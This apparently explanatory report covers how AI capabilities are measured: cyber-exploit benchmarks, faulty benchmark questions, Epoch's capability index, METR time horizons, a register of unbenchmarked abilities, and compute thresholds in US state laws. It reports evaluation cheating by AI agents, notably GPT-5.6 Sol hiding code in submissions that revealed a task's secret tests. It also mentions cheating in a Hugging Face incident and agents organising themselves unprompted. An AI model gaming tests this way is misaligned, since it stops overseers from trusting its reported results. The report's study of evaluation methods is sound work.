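Someone building a test first has to say exactly what it should measure. "Cyber abilities" is too broad, because Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview's advance in developing exploits clear but is unsure how much better the model is at finding vulnerabilities. In June 2026 there was still no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities.

Indirect evidence can't fill that gap. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to \$100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A good test of discovery would give each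 model the same code and budget.

ExploitGym's results depend heavily on how success is defined. The official count includes only exploits that use the flaw described in the task, and by that count Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Including exploits that use any other flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36, so the newer model has about six times as many successes instead of about ten. The broader count is more relevant to someone assessing the danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, but the official count is better for studying whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

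The next step is to choose the tasks, and a large number of attempts can make a test seem broader than it is. Anthropic's Firefox test has 250 attempts, but almost every successful one relied on the same two flaws, so the score mainly measured how reliably a model could exploit those two. Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did best, and Anthropic concluded that the model could exploit four distinct flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

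Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher after the two flaws were removed. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had recognised these flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that removing them led it to explore the others more thoroughly. A benchmark can understate a model's ability if it includes a promising approach that the model can't carry out. Reporting results for each task separately makes this easier to notice.

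The builder also has to decide whether to include tasks that may be impossible. ExploitBench uses only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable. ExploitGym doesn't filter out impossible tasks, so Epoch AI counts 65% as a perfect score, based on the paper's estimate of how many tasks are possible. This raises Mythos Preview's result from 17.5% to 27%. Unfiltered tasks are closer to an attacker's real situation, but they can lead agents to cheat, as in the Hugging Face incident.

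A human baseline makes the scores easier to interpret. AISI's 20 hours is an estimate, and we can't tell from it how many experts would give up or fail. Ideally, experts would attempt the tasks with the same tools, information and time limit as the model, and the builder would record their failures as well as their times. Ten experts spending 20 hours each on one network would use 200 hours of scarce labour, so the builder may have to give them only a random sample of the tasks. The experts would also find some of the broken tasks.

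### Scoring, secrecy and decisions

Counting only complete successes would have given Opus 4.6 a zero on AISI's network, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step. Counting steps distinguishes the two, but an attacker who stops after 22 of the 32 steps (69%) hasn't taken over the network. Small improvements per step can also have a large effect on the final result, as they can when every token of an answer has to be right. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each would complete the network in 3% of attempts, and one with a 98% chance would do so in 52%. The builder should report both the steps completed and the rate of complete success, using the first to follow progress and the second to judge what an attacker could achieve.

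A different weakness of SCONE-bench's dollar scoring is that a few valuable contracts can dominate the total. Mythos Preview also exploited all 12 contracts in the updated version, so the success rate on that version was already at its maximum when Anthropic published it.

It helps if software can grade the test. ExploitBench checks every exploit by running it several times under randomly varied conditions, so a model can't pass by supplying an answer that happened to work once. ExploitGym needs an AI judge to decide whether the model used the intended flaw, and that judge can make mistakes.

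Keeping the tasks private protects them from ending up in training data. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both use repaired flaws, and models may have been trained on descriptions of some of them. The updated SCONE-bench avoids this by using only attacks reported after the tested models' training data ended, but the next generation's training data may include those attacks. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. A sensible compromise is to publish a random sample, let reviewers check the rest in confidence, and hold back a reserve. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on the reserve, it has probably memorised some of them.

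Finally, the developer should decide before running the test what result would change its plans. For example, it might restrict any model that completes a defended network at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten, and so go unrestricted, 35% of the time. With 30 attempts, that would fall to 4%. The rule should also cover unclear results, such as a model that fails but is still improving when the budget runs out. AISI's scores for Mythos Preview were still rising at the test's limit of 100 million tokens.

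Without such a rule, a developer that sees three successes in ten can decide afterwards that three isn't many or that the network was unrealistic. Either objection may be right, but it is more convincing if the developer raised it before seeing the score.

### Faulty questions

Most large benchmarks contain some questions that are impossible to get right, because the official answer is wrong or the grading software rejects good solutions. They do little harm while models are weak. Suppose a share $e$ of the questions is faulty in this way and a model solves a share $a$ of the sound ones. The share of its failures that come from faulty questions is then

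$$\frac{e}{1 - a(1-e)}$$

If 5% of the questions are faulty, they cause about 10% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound questions, and about half of the failures of a model that solves 95% of them.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, was a standard test of programming when OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct repair, a model that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%. The forecasters who expected 88% by the end of 2025 may therefore have overestimated both the models and the highest score the benchmark allowed.

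OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct fixes, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, so it doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is broken.

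Epoch AI also had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath. In June 2026 it released a second version after addressing errors in 42% of all problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5%. The corrected tier has 43 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

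The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the rise of more than 90 points in 14 months reflects corrections to the problems as well as better models. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all the faulty ones without getting credit, its true score would have been only about 47%. Running the older models on the corrected problems would give a proper comparison.

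### When to make a test standard

Tests of the most advanced abilities don't stay useful for long. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's *2026 AI Index* that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% in 2025 | 100% on 35 of its 40 puzzles in April 2026 |
| UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles | No model could solve any before April 2025 | 73% in April 2026 |
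| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 |
| UK AISI's two simulated networks | First completion of one in April 2026 | Completion of both in May 2026 |

A shared test is still valuable during that time, because it makes developers' claims comparable. Anthropic's 181 Firefox exploits impressed people, but no other company had a comparable number. A standard test also makes it harder for a developer to report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, since customers and regulators can ask for the missing score. Scores are easiest to compare when every model is tested under identical conditions. ExploitBench runs every model in the same harness, while ExploitGym uses the one each developer recommends.

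The argument for waiting is that a fixed test gives developers something to train for. Armadin's agents beat the public cyber benchmarks in only four weeks. A standard also leads people to focus on whatever is easy to score. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested cyber capabilities mainly with hacking puzzles, which were a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out long attacks on real software. If governments had adopted AISI's undefended networks as the standard in April 2026, they would have chosen a test that AISI already expected to become too easy.

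These arguments apply to different parts of a test. The definition of the ability and the rules for reporting versions, budgets and failures can become standard early, because they help even when the tasks are new. The tasks should change regularly. Each new set could share some tasks with the last one, or the testers could run a few older models on it, so that scores stay comparable. Government testers face the same choice, including the US agencies that had until August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process.

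### Which abilities OpenAI tracks

A developer can't build and maintain a test for everything, so it needs a way to choose what to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how that company chooses. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to this version in September 2026.

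According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks an ability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI puts less understood dangers in "Research Categories", for which it is still developing tests and descriptions of how the harm might happen.

Under the second criterion, a capability can be tracked only if there is a test for it. Exploit development easily meets this criterion now that it has several benchmarks. The ability of hundreds of agents to organise themselves, which OpenAI's researchers had glimpsed by May 2026, would probably have failed it because nobody had a test for that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.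 OpenAI can reasonably reply that a threshold can't trigger safeguards if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the rule also gives a company little reason to finish a test quickly, because the ability stays untracked until then. Setting a deadline for a test in each research category, with temporary precautions in the meantime, would reduce this problem.

An ability can also lose its status as a critical risk without becoming weaker. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that version 2 of the framework no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. Gradual effects on public opinion don't fit the last criterion well, although they could still be serious.

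OpenAI defines capability thresholds for tracked abilities in words instead of benchmark scores. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold like this doesn't become outdated when a benchmark saturates, but someone has to judge whether the evidence meets it, and a test on undefended networks can't show what a model would do to well-protected ones.

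In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that extended beyond the framework. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour, so it could catch agents using an ability that no category covers. To apply this rule, OpenAI only has to compare a new model's overall capability with Sol's.

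## Tracking capabilities across models and over time

Comparing this year's models with those of 2023 is hard because today's models get nearly everything right on the old tests, and the old models would get nearly everything wrong on the new ones. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. To compare models across that gap, Epoch AI links many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR instead ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates what length of task a model can complete.

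### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and assume that the expected score depends on the gap between them:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

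A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises as models improve.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, and only model B has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. A's score of 50% then gives it an ability of 0. B's ability is 2, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. B scored 27% on the hard test, and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27, so that test must be one unit above B, at 3. C scored 73% on the hard test, so its ability is one unit above that test, at 4. A and C have no test in common, but on this scale C is four units ahead of A, and its predicted score on the easy test is 98%.

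The comparison of A with C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 98% on the easy test when its true rate was 95%, that three-point error would have moved B, the hard test and C up by almost a whole unit. Models that score near the middle on both tests therefore make the best links. Four scores are also too few to estimate the slopes, so the example had to assume them.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The data can't determine the zero point or unit size of the scale, so they fixed both using one old benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI's public index uses a scale that is easier to read, on which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet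 at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Epoch AI says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

The formula also shows why a single benchmark can track progress for only a limited time. Raising a model's score from 10% to 90% takes an improvement of $4.4/\alpha_b$ units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so they would cover that range in about two years on a benchmark with a slope $\alpha_b$ of 4. A builder can lower the slope by mixing easy and hard questions. But as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, this leaves few questions at each level of difficulty, so the scores are noisier.

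#### The current rate

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, the highest score at the time. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports gains of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024 and 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version since August 2025. The rates may differ mostly because they cover different periods. On the public index, scores also rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later.

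Internal versions can differ much more than that. Anthropic's draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary, warns that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because few results link the two sets. METR examined Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't judge the figure.

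One company's models can start improving faster even if the leading models as a group do not. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with its competitors.

Nobody knows, also, whether a one-point gain represents the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same size as the step from 115 to 130. In the example, the gap from A up to B equals the gap from B up to C only because the formula is logistic. Another S-shaped curve would keep the models in the same order but change the gaps. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for showing that progress has sped up.

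### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human working time, which is easier to picture than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model is expected to complete with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. An agent then attempts each task six times, reviewers look for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve is

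$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The slope $\beta$ describes how much harder a task gets for the agent each time its length doubles. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $P$:

$$t_P = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. This is because $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 16 hours is halved 2.3 times. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is less than five minutes.

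The gap can be even wider in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar because these systems' main weakness is unreliability. He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor measure of dependable work. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short.

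#### What the hours mean

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent also doesn't have an even chance on every 16-hour task, because its success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and got mixed results on the rest.

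The human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic and says the human testers were a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the human task times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of up to 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling all the human times would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

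However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than they look, and the models have improved faster than the chart shows.

#### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

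The next problem was cheating. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
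|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so the remaining data put almost no upper limit on the curve. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

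None of the three treatments shows whether Sol could have done the tasks without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the goal is to predict useful work. To estimate ability, it would be better to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and a capable model may find another loophole.

#### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published results from a larger suite, whose tasks are more open-ended and much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

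The models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So although these models can do a week of well-specified programming, they couldn't yet take over the work of evaluating AI capabilities.

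The time horizon and the index broadly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict one from the other fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$). By their formula, a horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about every four months at 0.55 units a year. Some agreement is expected because both measures rely heavily on tasks that software can grade. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use automatic checking in training. The time horizon and the index could therefore both exaggerate progress in other areas, even though they agree.

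### What a single number hides

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how unevenly one company's agents perform at real work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An average of these figures wouldn't help a manager decide which work to hand over.

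OpenAI also gives success rates by length of task:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula turns these into rough horizons if we assume that every task in a row has the length at the midpoint of that row's range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. With only two points for each curve, the 80% values are especially uncertain, but they help explain a dispute over whether AI progress is as fast as the charts suggest.

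Naam says it isn't. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on the index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's testers may have needed up to ten times as long as a specialist, so the messiness of real work would explain the remaining factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the charts predict, although at 50% the growth in OpenAI's figures is close to METR's.

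The 80% horizon understates progress when some tasks are ambiguous or impossible. If 15% of the tasks that people give an agent can't be done, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85% of the time, and one with small flaws stays below 80%. Naam's adjustment tries to allow for this. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's figures are still a better guide than METR's to what agents can do unsupervised, because OpenAI's come from actual work.

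The index hides similar differences between models. Ho and colleagues compared each model's scores with the scores predicted from its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. These differences, called residuals, are useful for finding capabilities. A model that scores far above its predicted score on one test may have an unusual strength, and an evaluator should look for related abilities that no test covers.

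Users also notice differences between models that benchmark scores don't measure. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied at 62 on another combined index, by the company Artificial Analysis, when Claude Fable 5.2 ran just below its highest setting. Yet he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and says most of the feedback he saw was negative. These are impressions, and partly about tendencies rather than capabilities, but users could not have learned them from the tied score.

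Neither number reflects an ability that its component tests don't measure. Claude's index score would be the same if it couldn't identify any authors, and METR's tasks test one agent at a time, so they wouldn't show that several hundred agents can organise themselves.

### Tracking abilities separately

UK AISI reports results for particular skills. For example, its expert-level hacking puzzles and simulated networks measure models' progress at attacking computers, and scores on them don't change when models get better at mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and its interim updates also discuss dangerous abilities field by field. But tests of separate skills saturate just as other benchmarks do, and each needs its own experts.

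Precautions often depend on a model's capabilities in a single field. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because of the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies couldn't prove that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out. One of them, Claude Opus 4, scores 2.26 on Ho and colleagues' scale, below the 2.51 of OpenAI's earlier o3. Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI, but the overall score would have been a poor guide to which model needed attention.

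#### Problems without an answer key

Sets of unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, avoid part of the saturation problem. Nobody knows the answers, so models can't have memorised them, and the hardest problems may stay unsolved for a long time. But the set shrinks as people and models solve the problems. Later models may have been trained on the published solutions, so their success on those problems is no longer evidence that they can do new mathematics.

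The difficulty of unsolved problems is also unknown until someone solves them. Two solutions may represent a large advance, or the problems may be ones that few people had seriously tried. A dated list of solutions that records the model, cost, number of attempts and amount of human help for each is therefore better than a percentage. A set of unsolved problems also can't distinguish between weaker models, which all score zero.

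Another approach is to give models a task with no perfect score. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compares how much an agent and a person must spend to make the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs about \$2,500 of human work.

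Six AI models, each with a budget of up to \$10,000, tried to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons, the budgets at which an agent and a person do equally well, ranged from \$0 to \$3,300. A test with a pass mark of 5% would have missed these differences because all six models would have scored zero.

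This measure can keep rising for years, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A model that starts from a later record will look worse than an equally good one that starts from an earlier record, so testers need to keep the starting point fixed. They also need to keep later solutions away from the models, since the competition publishes those solutions.

### How briefly an ability stays exclusive

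A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can restrict access to its own model, but it can't control an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and train further to remove safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. At 14 index points a year, that lag is a little under five points. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the best open-weight model is roughly one doubling behind.

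Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is skilled at developing exploits, on 7 April 2026. At the average lag of about four months, open-weight models would have caught up in that skill by about August. The average may not apply, because it describes general ability, and a developer of open-weight models could be further behind or ahead in a particular skill. Companies also keep some models to themselves before announcing them, which extends their lead over open-weight models beyond four months without giving the public more time to prepare.

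Evaluators have little time to respond. Researchers took only seven weeks to publish new exploit benchmarks, but even that was almost half of a four-month lead. If someone notes an ability and nobody tries to confirm it for three months, it may be available to everyone by the time a test exists.

### A register for unbenchmarked abilities

A simple register can prevent some of that delay. It needs one line for each ability, with the claim, the grade of the evidence, the date somebody first saw it, the models that people have rechecked and the event that should lead to a proper test. The entries below use the six grades of evidence from anecdote to replicated trial, and the triggers are suggestions:

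| Claim | Grade | First seen | Models checked | Trigger for building a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the author of an unpublished text without web access | 4 | Stories about GPT-4's base model; April 2026 in a public chat model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | A success rate above 10% on texts by strangers (already met) |
| Hundreds of agents organise themselves without instructions to do so | 2 | May 2026, as improvised message boards | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model, in one incident | The behaviour recurs in a sealed copy of the environment, or in another company's agents |
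| Notices an unexpected biological pattern in raw DNA | 2 | September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | A second model finds a pattern that researchers have planted |
| Helps beginners to do virus work in a laboratory | 5, inconclusive | 2025, from written biology tests | Models from mid-2025 | A small pilot with a current model shows faster progress on the main steps |

The claim in each entry should be narrow enough for somebody to prove it wrong. "Understands writing style" could mean almost anything, but the next evaluator will know what to try if the claim specifies unpublished texts and no web access. The entry should also link to the original prompts and harness, since a recheck under different conditions may fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

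The date recorded for an ability is when people noticed it, which may be long after it first appeared. Running the same prompts on older models can correct the date. If a model from a year earlier also succeeds, the ability isn't a sign of sudden progress, and open-weight models may already have it.

Rechecks should be cheap enough to run on every important release. Forty fixed tasks are enough to notice a rise in success rate from 20% to 50%, but a rise from 20% to 30% would be about the size of the noise. A better harness or a much larger budget is also a good reason to recheck, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. Every recheck should include the best open-weight model, because if it succeeds, restricting access no longer works.

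The trigger should depend on the possible harm as well as the grade. Waiting for a measured success rate is reasonable if the ability is harmless, but if it could help an attacker, two independent reports may be enough to start building, because waiting for better evidence could use up the four months. Someone also has to be responsible for each entry and have the budget to act on it. OpenAI's researchers had seen the message boards in May, and a register would have changed little if nobody had been responsible for following them up.

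An entry can close once developers routinely report results on a good test. The photo location entry could have closed after IMAGEO-Bench appeared in 2025, if developers had adopted it. Failed rechecks shouldn't close an entry, because the next model may succeed. If nobody has rechecked an ability for several model generations, the owner should change its status to "unknown" so readers don't mistake an old failure for evidence about current models.

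## Defining frontier models by training compute

A law for frontier models has to classify every model as frontier or not, whereas a register can list an ability as "unknown". Legislators have mostly used a threshold of training compute, which a developer can calculate without testing the model. However, this threshold often separates models of similar ability.

### Calculating a model's compute

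Training compute, $C$, is usually estimated as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the network forward takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, with 405 billion parameters (as in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model) and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

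$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and below the $10^{26}$ that US states use. Now take a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

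$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The second model is below both thresholds, although it has more than twice as many parameters as the first and trains on nearly twice as much text. Someone who entered all trillion parameters by mistake would get $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ and put the model above both. We can't tell from the totals which model is more capable, because developers use mixture-of-experts designs to get more ability out of each operation.

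A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week. At that rate, $10^{26}$ operations would take 10,000 chips about a year. Chips don't run at full speed throughout a training run, so the developer also needs to know what share of peak speed the run achieved.

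There is no standard way of measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for most models, but the details do matter for models close to a threshold. An outsider whose estimate may be off by a factor of two can't tell whether a model estimated at between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$ is above the states' threshold.

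### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the definition by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
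|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute line | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | \$500 million | \$500 million | \$500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

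The California details come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. The New York details come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the dates from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the Illinois law's staggered start and describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonized. The Illinois definitions and reporting deadline in the table come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed.

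A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. It must publish a short report on each frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had revenues above \$500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than \$1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Compute therefore determines which developers have duties, and the largest must also assess their models' capabilities.

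Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement when they narrowed SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from \$100 million to \$500 million.

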